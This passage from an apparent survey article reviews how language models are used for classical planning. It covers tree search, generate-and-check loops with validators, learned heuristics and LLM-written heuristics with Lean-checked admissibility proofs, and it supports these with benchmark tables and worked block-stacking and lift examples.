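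The three-block problem, with C on A and the goal A on B on C, shows how. If we count a lift and a placement as one move, the shortest plan has three moves and has to begin by putting C on the table. Suppose that the program runs three rounds of one move each and keeps two positions per round. The scores here are invented:

| First move | Result | Model's score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C | B/C/A | 8 | Yes |
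| C onto B | C/B, A | 5 | Yes |
| C onto the table | A, B, C | 4 | No |

The scores look reasonable, since putting B on C achieves half the goal and putting C on B frees A, while putting C on the table makes no visible progress. But the program has now deleted the only branch that reaches the goal in three moves, and even perfect scores in the remaining rounds can't bring it back. From B/C/A, the only legal move leads back to the start. From C/B, A, the solver still has to put C on the table and then build the tower, which makes four moves in all.

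Greedy best-first search also tried B on C first, but it recovered because it had stored the position it passed over.

Scoring errors also compound over the rounds, as errors do in a long plan. If only one branch leads to the goal and the scorer has a 90% chance of keeping it in each round, the branch survives six rounds only 53% of the time. Keeping more branches per round makes losing the right one less likely, but each extra branch requires more calls to the model.

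### Generate and check

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, called LLM-Modulo. The model writes a complete plan, and a program checks it. If the plan fails, the program reports the errors and the model tries again, until a plan passes or the budget runs out. Because the check is exact, any plan the program accepts is valid.

On the three-block problem, a model might begin by picking up B, stacking it on C and then picking up A. A validator would stop at the third action and report that A is not clear. It would not suggest putting C on the table first, so the model would still have to work that out.

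The loop therefore helps only if the model sometimes writes a valid plan. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of success within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next table uses 15 attempts. Its last column shows the chance that the first accepted plan is valid when a fallible judge, such as a second call to the model, replaces the program. We assume this judge accepts 95% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones.

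| Chance that one plan is valid | Exact checker finds a valid plan in 15 attempts | First plan the judge accepts is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% | 54% |
| 5% | 54% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 5% |

An exact checker raises success most on problems of middling difficulty. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, checking 15 independent attempts raises its chance of success by 49 percentage points, but if the chance is 1%, the gain is only 13 points. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misreads a rule may misread it every time.

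The judge does worst on the hardest problems, because invalid plans far outnumber valid ones there. If 1% of the model's plans are valid, the judge accepts about 20 of the 99 invalid plans written for each valid one.

### When the model is its own judge

Experiments by Kambhampati's group found that models made their plans worse by critiquing them, while exact checkers made them better. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), which cites that work, evaluated Tree of Thoughts on 40 solvable problems from five domains, described in English. The search ran for six rounds. In each round, the model proposed three continuations of every partial plan and scored them, and the program kept the best two. No program tracked the state or checked any move until the plan was complete.

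| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Average tokens per problem | 1,500 | 4,300 | 32,300 |

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and did worse with three of the four models. With only 40 problems, none of the differences is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the losses may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The search was also too shallow for some problems. Its six rounds added at most three actions each, for a maximum of 18, while the longest optimal plan had 63.

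About half of the plans contained an illegal action, whichever prompting method the model used. A program can detect such an action immediately. To test whether a model could too, the researchers had agents carry out their plans one action at a time, with an illegal action ending the run. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed each action first. Illegal actions ended 66% of the runs with this critic and 67% without it. The critic had only the information given to the first call, so it probably made the same mistakes. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15% of runs with the critic reached the call limit, compared with 0.6% without it.

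Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that an exact validator intercept illegal actions instead. They leave open whether agents would then recover.

### Blocksworld with a simulator

An earlier experiment comes close to that test. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude Haiku 4.5 to a simulator for PDDL problems. The model could list the legal actions, carry one out, see the new state and go back to the start. An illegal action only produced an error message. The second arm, called direct planning, was really a generate-and-check loop in which the model wrote whole plans, a validator checked them, and the model started again after a failure without being told why.

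Both arms, and the classical planner Fast Downward, had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld problems.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | None |
| Model with simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Whole plans, with retries | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |

The simulator arm solved three more problems but used 14.4 million more tokens, or 4.8 million per extra problem. Göbel and colleagues ran each method once, so a difference of three problems could easily be luck.

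The simulator's advantage did not grow with difficulty. On the ten problems from number 80 to 90, near the hard end of the set, the model solved two with the simulator and five by writing whole plans, while Fast Downward solved seven. On the 15 problems that Fast Downward could not solve in time, the model did better with the simulator, solving four, including one with a 186-action plan, compared with two by writing whole plans. Ten of the 15 were not solved by any method.

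The whole-plan arm's results also fit the arithmetic of repeated attempts. It typically needed two attempts on the problems it solved and made 15 on the problems it failed, so the model's chance of writing a valid plan for the failed problems was probably very small on each attempt.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the feedback. The simulator shows whether an action was legal and what state it led to, but not whether that state is any closer to the goal. The model has to judge its own progress, and it sometimes did so badly. It gave up on six problems as unsolvable, but the whole-plan arm solved four of them. In software engineering, by contrast, a failing test often points to the fault. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, but have not tested this.

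### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which programs for Go and chess made famous, gets an estimate of progress by trying moves out. It repeats four steps from the current position:

1. Selection: follow the stored tree downwards, choosing at each position a move that has done well or that few attempts have explored.
2. Expansion: on reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Evaluation: estimate how good the position is, for example by playing random moves from it to the end.
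4. Backpropagation: add the result to the average of every position along the route.

The program then makes the move that did best and starts again from there. A language model can supply a prior, meaning a probability for each move before the search has any results. One common selection rule picks the move with the highest value of

*q* + *c* × π × √*M* / (1 + *m*),

where *q* is the average result of the move so far, π its prior, *m* the number of times the search has tried it, and *M* the number of visits to the position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

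Here is the rule on the three-block problem after nine visits, with *c* at 1.25 and other numbers invented:

| Move | Prior | Tries | Average result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| C onto the table | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C onto B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

The model ranked the tempting wrong move first, and the search tried it most often. The results then favoured putting C on the table, so the search tried that next. It could do this because, unlike Tree of Thoughts, it had not deleted any moves. But this correction works only if the average results help distinguish good moves from bad ones.

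*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of search to Sokoban with Qwen2.5-14B, a model without reasoning training. The method follows several routes through the tree at once, called particles, and merges those that reach the same position. At each new position, the model answered eight times, and the share of answers naming each move became that move's prior. An exact simulator then played random moves from there to evaluate the position. The method made good use of extra particles, and in Sokoban and the other games tested it matched or beat the usual ways of running such a search in parallel.

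The levels were easy, however. All 200 had a single box and a solution of at most 20 moves, and the researchers had confirmed this using breadth-first search without a language model. With 32 particles and eight rounds, one move could take about 2,000 answers from the model. Having a model write search code once per domain spreads the computation over many problems.

Random play is also a poor guide on harder levels. If only one sequence of ten moves solves a level and each move has four options, a random player finds it about once in a million tries. Nearly every evaluation is then zero, so the evaluations don't help the search choose between moves. In *SPIRAL*, Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues also say that this search is often ineffective when rewards are sparse. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that tree search works best where a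 reliable check exists, as in mathematics and code with tests. In such areas, studies often report gains of 10 to 40% over writing a single answer. In PDDL planning, a validator can reliably check a finished plan, but it cannot determine whether a legal partial plan is leading toward the goal.

### Letting the model steer the search

The exploration constant, *c*, is another weakness, because a good value for one problem can be useless for another. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, ran Monte Carlo tree search with GPT-4o on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. It solved all of them with *c* at 0.5, 2% at 1.0 and none at 2.5.

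Their alternative, LLM-First Search, leaves this choice to the model. At each step, the program shows the model the current state and the legal actions and prompts it to decide whether to continue on this path. If the model continues, it scores the actions, and the program carries out the highest-scoring one and adds the others to a queue ordered by score. Otherwise, the program continues from the highest-scoring entry in the queue. The program maintains this queue itself, whereas in the tests on ACPBench Hard, models kept such lists in their own scratch files and gained little from them.

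Herr and colleagues compared this with other searches on Sudoku and Countdown. The best-first search in the table uses the model's scores as its heuristic.

| Model | Search | Countdown, 5 numbers | Countdown, 7 numbers | Sudoku, 4×4 | Sudoku, 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tree of Thoughts | 9% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Best-first | 49% | 11% | 41% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Monte Carlo | 60% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
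| GPT-4o | LLM-First | 63% | 47% | 97% | 2% |
| o3-mini | Best-first | 53% | 13% | 61% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Monte Carlo | 69% | 41% | 91% | 4% |
| o3-mini | LLM-First | 71% | 79% | 97% | 25% |

Tree of Thoughts solved 82% of Countdown problems with three numbers, but its success rate fell sharply on larger problems, as we would expect from a search that cannot backtrack. On Countdown, LLM-First Search's lead over Monte Carlo search grew with difficulty, from 3 to 15 points with GPT-4o and from 1 to 38 points with o3-mini. On 6×6 Sudoku, however, GPT-4o solved almost nothing with any search method, and the choice of method made a difference only with o3-mini, the stronger model.

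Herr and colleagues compared searches only with one another and did not test either model without a search, so the table does not show how much searching added. The problems are also not hard for ordinary programs. With seven numbers, there are about 232 million sequences of operations that use them all, and a computer can try every one.

### Taking moves back in Spatial-Gym

Going back helps only if the solver can tell when it has gone wrong. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* with Spatial-Gym, a set of puzzles in which the solver draws a line along the edges of a grid from a start to an end. Symbols on the grid set the rules, such as that the line must pass through certain dots or separate squares of different colours. People solve 98% of the puzzles.

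Eight open models tried 500 puzzles in three ways. They wrote the whole line at once, or chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, or did the latter with the option of taking moves back. The strongest model was GPT-OSS 120B:

| Difficulty level | Whole line at once | One move at a time | With moves taken back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 52.3% | 31.4% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
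| 3 | 9.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| All | 21.6% | 16.0% | 10.2% |

Each addition made this model's overall result worse. Weaker models gained a little. For example, R1 Distill 32B rose from 3.6% to 5.2% and then 6.8%, partly because the list of legal moves prevented badly formed answers. At level 5 the gains disappeared for all models, and none solved more than about 1% of the puzzles when it could take moves back. Results had been no better in the 8-puzzle test, where a program also listed the legal moves.

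The models also made poor use of the option to go back. With it, GPT-OSS reached the end point in 94% of the puzzles instead of 85%, but broke a rule on the way more often. Kaesberg and colleagues found that models took moves back to shorten the line, when a correct solution often needs a detour. A program that takes the shortest route and ignores the rules solves 6.4% of the puzzles, and the solve rates of both strong and weak models moved towards that figure. The program running the puzzle checks the rules only when the line reaches the end, so the model isn't told when a half-drawn line has already failed. Choosing one move at a time used more than five times as many tokens as writing the whole line, and the option to go back roughly doubled the token count again.

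### Do reasoning models still need the framework?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue in the title of the LLM-Modulo paper that language models "can't plan, but can help planning". On this view, a model supplies good guesses, and only an exact checker can turn them into reliable plans. The results for older models support this, as does the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution, which GPT-4.1 mini could produce only because a program kept track of the position and counted the votes.

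Others argue that reasoning models now do much of this work themselves. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study partly for that reason. Even among the older models they tested, the choice of model mattered more than the prompting method. Average success ranged from 17% to 61% across the four models but only from 28% to 48% across the six methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one attempt and no checker, later solved more of the planning tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues than any single classical planner.

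Some reasoning models still do better with outside help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports 91% success on Tower of Hanoi for a system that combines model agents with PDDL, compared with 73% for GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-Thinking also more than doubled its success rate on the 8-puzzle when given feedback and more attempts.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because searching for a plan and checking it are separate steps. A strong reasoning model may no longer need a program to choose its next move, but it can still write an invalid plan, which a validator can catch with almost no computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 standard tasks, and it is unknown how many it would have solved if a validator had told it whether each plan was valid and it had been given a few more attempts.

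## Do learned or machine-written heuristics solve the hard problems?

A search that uses a language model at every step can need thousands of calls per problem, and the model's scores are often poor. Researchers can instead prepare a heuristic before testing and give it to an ordinary search program. The heuristic is usually either a neural network trained to estimate the distance to the goal or code written by a language model. The search program stores the states and applies the rules, so a bad heuristic can make it slow or unsuccessful but cannot make it return an illegal plan.

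### Training a language model to estimate distances

In *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models*, Gupta and Li (2024) fine-tuned language models to guide A\* search on mazes, Sokoban and sliding-tile puzzles. Their training examples came from problems that A\* had already solved. On a shortest path of 30 steps, the state after step 12 is 18 steps from the goal, so each solved problem gives the correct distance for every state on its path. The models learned to predict the gap between the true distance and a quick estimate such as the Manhattan distance.

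In Gupta and Li's maze experiment, accurate distances mattered most near the goal. They gave a search perfect distances, then added random errors, typically of about four steps, to two of its three stages. Plain A* expanded 1.54 times as many states as the guided search when only the last stage was error-free, and 1.08 times as many when only the first stage was.

In Sokoban, a model trained on two-box levels cut the number of states the search expanded by a factor of about 8 on new two-box levels and about 11 on levels with two to four boxes. Roughly a quarter of the solutions were longer than necessary, because a learned heuristic can overestimate the distance to the goal. Across the study, the guided search needed up to 15 times fewer steps but ran at most 5 times faster, presumably because each step involved running a neural network.

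### Networks that also propose moves

A network can also suggest what to do next. Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search*, trained two small networks for each of four domains, using 100,000 problems that LAMA had solved. One network has the GPT-2 design and writes plans action by action. The other estimates the remaining distance. Their search program, OCLGen, repeats five steps until its time runs out:

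1. Pick a depth at random, meaning a number of moves from the start.
2. Among the unexplored states at that depth, take the one with the lowest estimated distance to the goal.
3. Let the plan-writing network continue from there for a limited number of actions.
4. Wherever that network had low confidence in an action, try all the other legal actions too.
5. Estimate the distance from the new states and store them.

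The random depth corrects a bias toward deeper states. LAMA's first plans are often too long, so a network that learns from them overestimates distances. Suppose it overestimates by 50%, and two unexplored states both lie on 20-step plans, one 4 steps from the start and the other 14. They have 16 and 6 steps left, but the network estimates 24 and 9. A* adds the steps already taken and gets 28 and 23, so it expands the deeper state first although both are equally good. Comparing only states at the same depth removes this bias.

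Branching only at uncertain points keeps the search small. With 10 legal actions in every state, there are 1,111,110 action sequences of up to six steps. If the network is confident in nine out of ten states, the average number of branches per state falls to 1.9, and only about 97 sequences remain.

With 10 minutes per problem, OCLGen solved nearly all of 1,000 new problems in each domain, but so did LAMA. Among problems that LAMA had failed to solve in 20 minutes, OCLGen solved all 66 in Logistics and 234 of 250 in Sokoban, where its plans averaged 349 steps. The plan-writing network accounts for most of this success, since repeatedly sampling whole plans from it, without the search, solved 65 of these Logistics problems and 227 of the Sokoban ones. A* guided only by the distance network solved about a third of the ordinary Sokoban problems and under 2% of the ordinary Logistics problems.

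The search contributed more to the quality of the plans. Gieselmann and colleagues ran it on new problems, retrained both networks on the shorter plans it found, and repeated this three times. OCLGen then found a shortest plan for all 630 Blocksworld problems and 463 of the 489 Sokoban problems for which an optimal planner had established the minimum, sometimes after many hours. LAMA, given 20 minutes per problem, found shortest plans for 601 and 441. But the networks accept only up to a fixed number of objects, so the results don't show that they can handle much larger problems.

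### Learning from its own searches

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) presents GSP, a system that learns a heuristic without solved examples. GSP starts with an untrained network and alternates between searching and learning. It searches with weighted A*, which doubles the heuristic's estimate and so favours states that look close to the goal. The network scores each legal action, and the score should equal minus the number of steps to the goal if the solver takes that action.

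After each search, the network trains on the actions the search tried. It learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an action's target is the best score available afterwards, minus one for the step. A plan found by the search sets a minimum for these targets. For example, if the plan reaches the goal ten steps after choosing an action, that action's target is at least −10, even if the network's estimate is −14. Actions that lead to dead ends get a fixed penalty.

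The network treats a problem as a graph of objects linked by facts, so it accepts any number of objects. Aichmüller and colleagues trained it for 12 hours on each of ten domains from the 2023 planning competition and tested it on much larger problems. They used the network as a solver by itself, taking the action with the best score at every step, and also used its scores to guide a search.

| Domain | Network alone | Network with search | LAMA |
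|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Miconic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Ferry | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Childsnack | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

In Blocksworld, the network generalised far beyond its training problems, which had at most 29 blocks. It solved every test problem, including one with 488. Averaged over the ten domains, the network alone and LAMA both solved about 62% of the problems, but their results on individual domains were very different. The graph network cannot distinguish some situations that matter in Rovers and Satellite. This is a known limit of the design, and Aichmüller and colleagues blame it for the network's results in those two domains.

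Adding a search made the results worse in eight domains. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this partly to the enormous number of legal actions in the test problems, over 46 million in the first state of the hardest Childsnack problem. They also say the network is better at ranking the actions in one state than at comparing states from different parts of the search, and that its comparisons between states get worse first on large problems. Search helped only in Sokoban and Floortile, where a greedy choice more often leads to a dead end.

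Sokoban levels of a familiar size were much easier. On levels with a 10×10 grid and four boxes, the network solved 681 of 1,000 alone and all 1,000 with a search. The search expanded 207 states on average, compared with 1,050 for DeepCubeA, an earlier learning system. The competition levels go up to 99×99 squares and 79 boxes.

### The 24-puzzle, where there was nothing to learn from

The 24-puzzle is the 8-puzzle on a five-by-five board, which raises the number of solvable arrangements to about 7.8 × 10²⁴. GSP solved none of 1,000 test puzzles because its searches had failed on every training puzzle. Without a solution, the network has no data for learning which states are close to the goal, so the next search is guided no better than the last.

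Two earlier learning methods solved all 1,000 puzzles. They increased the search budget after each failure and used simpler networks that run faster but work for only one board size. Starting with easier puzzles might also have helped, but Aichmüller and colleagues used the earlier work's training puzzles, which were not easy.

### Thought of Search

Training a network takes hours for each domain, and running it can be slow. On one set of box-pushing puzzles, GSP's search expanded about 30 times fewer states than LAMA's but averaged 576 seconds per solved puzzle, compared with 41 for LAMA. A language model can instead write a heuristic as ordinary code, which runs much faster.

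Thought of Search, which Katz and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to write two Python functions for a domain. One lists every state that a legal action can reach from a given state, and the other checks whether a state satisfies the goal. In the three-block problem, where C starts on A, the first function should return three arrangements: all the blocks on the table, C on B, and B on C on A. A standard method such as breadth-first search then calls these functions as often as needed, without calling the model again.

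If both functions are correct, the search finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out that a person has to give feedback when the functions are wrong, and that a search without a heuristic can solve only small problems. Their method addresses the second limit by asking the model to write the heuristic.

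### The best of 25 heuristics

Corrêa and colleagues leave the rules in PDDL, so the model's code never decides which moves are legal. Their method has four steps:

1. They write one prompt for each domain. It contains the domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, some code from the planner and a checklist of common mistakes.
2. They send this prompt to the language model 25 times, which gives 25 different Python functions. Some of them crash, and the researchers don't replace those.
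3. They run a greedy best-first search with each function on up to 99 small training tasks, with five minutes per task. The function that solves the most tasks wins. Speed breaks ties.
4. The winner guides the same search on 90 larger test tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each. The language model plays no further part.

The training and test tasks come from the same competition as GSP's, with the same jump in size from training to test. In a trial with Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the benefit of asking repeatedly for functions came from the first five.

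The function that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each misplaced block in the goal, plus 2 for every block on top of it. We can compare it with counting unmet goal facts on the three-block problem, where the goal is A on B on C. As before, one move means a lift and a placement.

| First move | Unmet goal facts | R1's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C onto the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 2 | 4 |
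| B onto C, which is still on A | 1 | 5 |

Counting goal facts gives the best score to the move that buries A. R1's function gives that move the worst score, because it leaves two blocks on top of A, and gives the best score to the right move, putting C on the table. On the next move, B onto C scores best, with an estimate of 1, and then moving A onto B finishes the plan. The search expands three states instead of five and never backtracks. The function can overestimate the distance to the goal, but that is harmless when any valid plan will do.

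R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test tasks across eight domains. FF, a standard heuristic that works for any domain, solved 243 in the same planner and 295 in a much faster one written in C++. The best previous method for learning a heuristic from training tasks solved 371. The paper's experiments cost about $7 in total in model fees.

### GPT-5 as programmer and as planner

Newer models have done better. On the paper's accompanying leaderboard, GPT-5's heuristics solved 450 of the 720 tasks. Fast Downward Stone Soup, a competition planner that combines several search methods, solved 448, and LAMA solved 396. GPT-5's heuristics ran in a teaching planner written in Python, while the other two planners are optimised C++ programs.

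We can also compare GPT-5's heuristics with the plans it wrote directly for Corrêa and colleagues in the same eight domains. The heuristics were tested on 90 competition tasks per domain and the direct plans on 45 new ones, but Corrêa and colleagues generated the new tasks with the same range of sizes. LAMA ran on both sets, so its results help check whether they are similarly difficult.

| Domain | GPT-5's heuristics | GPT-5's direct plans | LAMA, first set | LAMA, second set |
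|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 79 of 90 (88%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | 61% | 62% |
| Miconic | 90 of 90 (100%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | 100% | 100% |
| Transport | 70 of 90 (78%) | 27 of 45 (60%) | 73% | 73% |
| Rovers | 40 of 90 (44%) | 14 of 45 (31%) | 76% | 76% |
| Sokoban | 30 of 90 (33%) | 15 of 45 (33%) | 44% | 47% |
| Floortile | 12 of 90 (13%) | 10 of 45 (22%) | 13% | 22% |
| Childsnack | 61 of 90 (68%) | 38 of 45 (84%) | 39% | 40% |
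| Spanner | 68 of 90 (76%) | 45 of 45 (100%) | 33% | 33% |
| All | 450 of 720 (63%) | 205 of 360 (57%) | 55% | 57% |

LAMA solved almost the same share of each set in every domain except Floortile, so the sets seem about equally hard and the comparison is reasonably fair. The largest gain was in Blocksworld. GPT-5 could describe how far a state was from the goal much more reliably than it could write out hundreds of correct moves.

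Writing a heuristic made no difference in Sokoban. In Childsnack and Spanner, GPT-5 did better by planning directly, which suits their repetitive plans. The overall gain from writing heuristics is therefore only about six percentage points.

The heuristics written by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 30 of the 90 Sokoban levels, probably the same 30 smaller ones.

### Repairing a heuristic with counterexamples

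Picking the best of 25 functions gives the model no information about why the other 24 were worse. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp replaced this selection with a repair loop in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (May 2026). They wanted heuristics good enough for hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and stores no alternatives to go back to, so it gets stuck if no available move lowers the estimate.

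A program therefore follows every chain of improving moves on the training tasks and looks for a state where all the chains end before the goal. When it finds one, it stops and sends the model that state and the estimates for it and its neighbours. The model writes a new function and the program checks again, up to ten times.

One of these repairs concerns a Blocksworld problem with a deadlock. Block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an initial estimate of 4. After the hand lifted block 3, the heuristic added a penalty of 2 because block 1 was covering block 3's destination, and subtracted 1 for the block in hand, which raised the estimate to 5. Lifting block 1 first also gave 5, so both possible first moves seemed to lead away from the goal and hill climbing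 stopped.

The repaired function detects that neither block can reach its goal position until the other moves, and it adds the penalty at the start. The starting estimate becomes 6, and lifting either block lowers it to 5.

The loop needed an average of 3.4 functions per domain instead of 25. Checking them took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the code and each test task had a five-minute limit, hill climbing with the loop's functions solved an average of 623 of 900 tasks in ten domains. Greedy best-first search with the best of 25 functions from the same model solved 573, and hill climbing with those same functions solved 430.

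Pereira and colleagues also tested a loop that showed the model which task had failed and how many states the search had expanded, but not where the heuristic went wrong. That version solved 573 tasks with greedy best-first search and 412 with hill climbing. The difference therefore seems to come from the specific counterexample.

In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once. All the other failures were timeouts, including in Sokoban, where the result was once again 30 of 90. A function that always guides hill climbing correctly through a level must in effect solve that level, so the function is probably doing the search itself and taking just as long.

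### Admissible heuristics with machine-checked proofs

None of these heuristics guarantees the shortest plan. A* search guarantees it if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that the estimate *h*(*s*) never exceeds the minimum number of steps from any state *s* to the goal.

Testing cannot establish that a heuristic is admissible, because admissibility has to hold in every state of every task, including tasks far larger than any in the training set. In LeanPlan (October 2026), Pereira and colleagues had a language model write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible. The code and the proof are both in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof.

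Their heuristic for Miconic, the lift domain, shows how this works. It adds up three numbers:

- twice the number of passengers still waiting, since each has to board and later leave
- the number of passengers in the lift, since each still has to leave
- the number of different floors where the lift must still pick up or drop off these passengers, not counting the floor it is on

Suppose that the lift is at floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3.

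| State | Waiting | In the lift | Floors to visit | Estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, lift at floor 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lift at floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Passenger has boarded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lift at floor 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger has left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the estimate is exact. If the lift went to floor 4 first, that step would be wasted and the estimate would still be 4, for a total of 5. A* finds the four-step plan before it expands that state.

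The heuristic can also be too low. Suppose a second passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2. The estimate is 6, with 4 for the two waiting passengers and 2 for the floors. The shortest plan has 7 steps because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice.

The proof that it is never too high has two parts. First, the estimate is zero once everyone has arrived. Second, no action lowers it by more than its cost, or in symbols

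*h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′),

where *a* is an action with cost *c*(*a*) that leads from *s* to *s*′. In Miconic every action costs 1. Moving the lift removes at most one floor from the count. When a passenger boards, their contribution drops from 2 to 1, and when they leave, it drops from 1 to 0. Neither action changes the number of floors, which already excludes the current one. If the estimate starts at 6 and falls by at most 1 per action, any plan needs at least 6 actions.

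### How LeanPlan gets its proofs, and what they achieve

The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked as a coding agent that could run the planner and the proof checker. It tried about ten heuristics per domain and produced an accepted proof for each of the thirteen domains. Each domain took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30.

Its work counts as finished only if it passes a separate program's checks. The program rejects any file that skips a proof or adds an assumption as an axiom, then rebuilds everything. It also requires the heuristic to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and to expand fewer states overall on the tasks both solve.

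A proof may rely on facts that PDDL does not guarantee, such as that no block has two blocks directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches and rejects any task that breaks them. The checks also found a mistake in one of the competition's training tasks, where a robot stood on a tile listed as clear.

With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks and Scorpion solved 221. Most of the difference comes from Spanner (72 against 30), where a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners. LeanPlan's heuristic rules out any state in which too few usable spanners remain. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion solved more tasks in four domains, including Sokoban (31 to 30). LeanPlan's Sokoban heuristic calculates each box's distance as if the other boxes were not in the way, so it ignores the interactions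 that make levels hard.

The results on large tasks are better evidence of generalisation. Among the 595 tests with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13, so most remained unsolved.

Three of the thirteen domains were new, so they could not have appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol's public training data. They involve routing qubits in a quantum computer, moving water between tanks, and aligning the wheels of a mechanical model of the solar system. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 tasks in these domains, compared with 51 for Scorpion. LeanPlan's checks rejected three of the water tasks because the proof did not cover them.

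### Programs that write whole plans

Language models can also write a program that produces the entire plan without a search, like the short function for the Tower of Hanoi. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* cites earlier work in which Silver and colleagues asked language models for such programs for PDDL domains. *Geneplan* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to repeatedly improve Python planners, favouring those that produce short plans. Across eight domains, two of them new, its planners scored 0.91 on average, against 0.93 for the best classical planners. The score is 1 for a plan as short as the best known one and 0 for no plan.

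A program like this needs a simple method that works for the whole domain, such as moving every block onto the table first in Blocksworld. No such method is known for Sokoban, so Corrêa and colleagues ask for heuristics instead.

### What the methods need

All these systems start from an exact description of the problem that a computer can execute, usually in PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust code instead, so it can also handle problems that are hard to express in PDDL, and it often matches the best planners for problems involving numbers. When a problem is given as a picture or a paragraph, a person or a program must first translate it into such a description. A mistake at this step, like GPT-5-mini's miscounting of Sokoban corridors, can lead a correct planner to solve the wrong problem.

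The methods also need practice tasks. OCLGen used 100,000 solved problems per domain, GSP used 70 unsolved ones, and LeanPlan had 20 in each new domain. These tasks must be small enough to solve but varied enough to reveal mistakes. The three refused water tasks had features missing from the training set, and a more varied set might have produced a heuristic that covered them.

Preparing heuristics is worthwhile only if they are used repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1's 25 heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, or less than a cent for each of 90 test tasks. LeanPlan's preparation costs $17.30 and takes 70 minutes. That is about 19 cents per task over 90 tasks, but for a single problem it would all go into one plan. The method in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* is closer to the single-problem case because it writes new heuristics for every task, and Corrêa and colleagues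 criticise it for the extra cost.

### Has the model overcome its weakness or gone around it?

The next table compares how often the same model succeeds at writing heuristics and at writing plans in the eight domains for which both results exist. The heuristics come from the best-of-25 method. As before, the test sets differ, so the comparison needs caution.

| Model | Tasks solved with its heuristics | Tasks solved with its direct plans |
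|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 6% |
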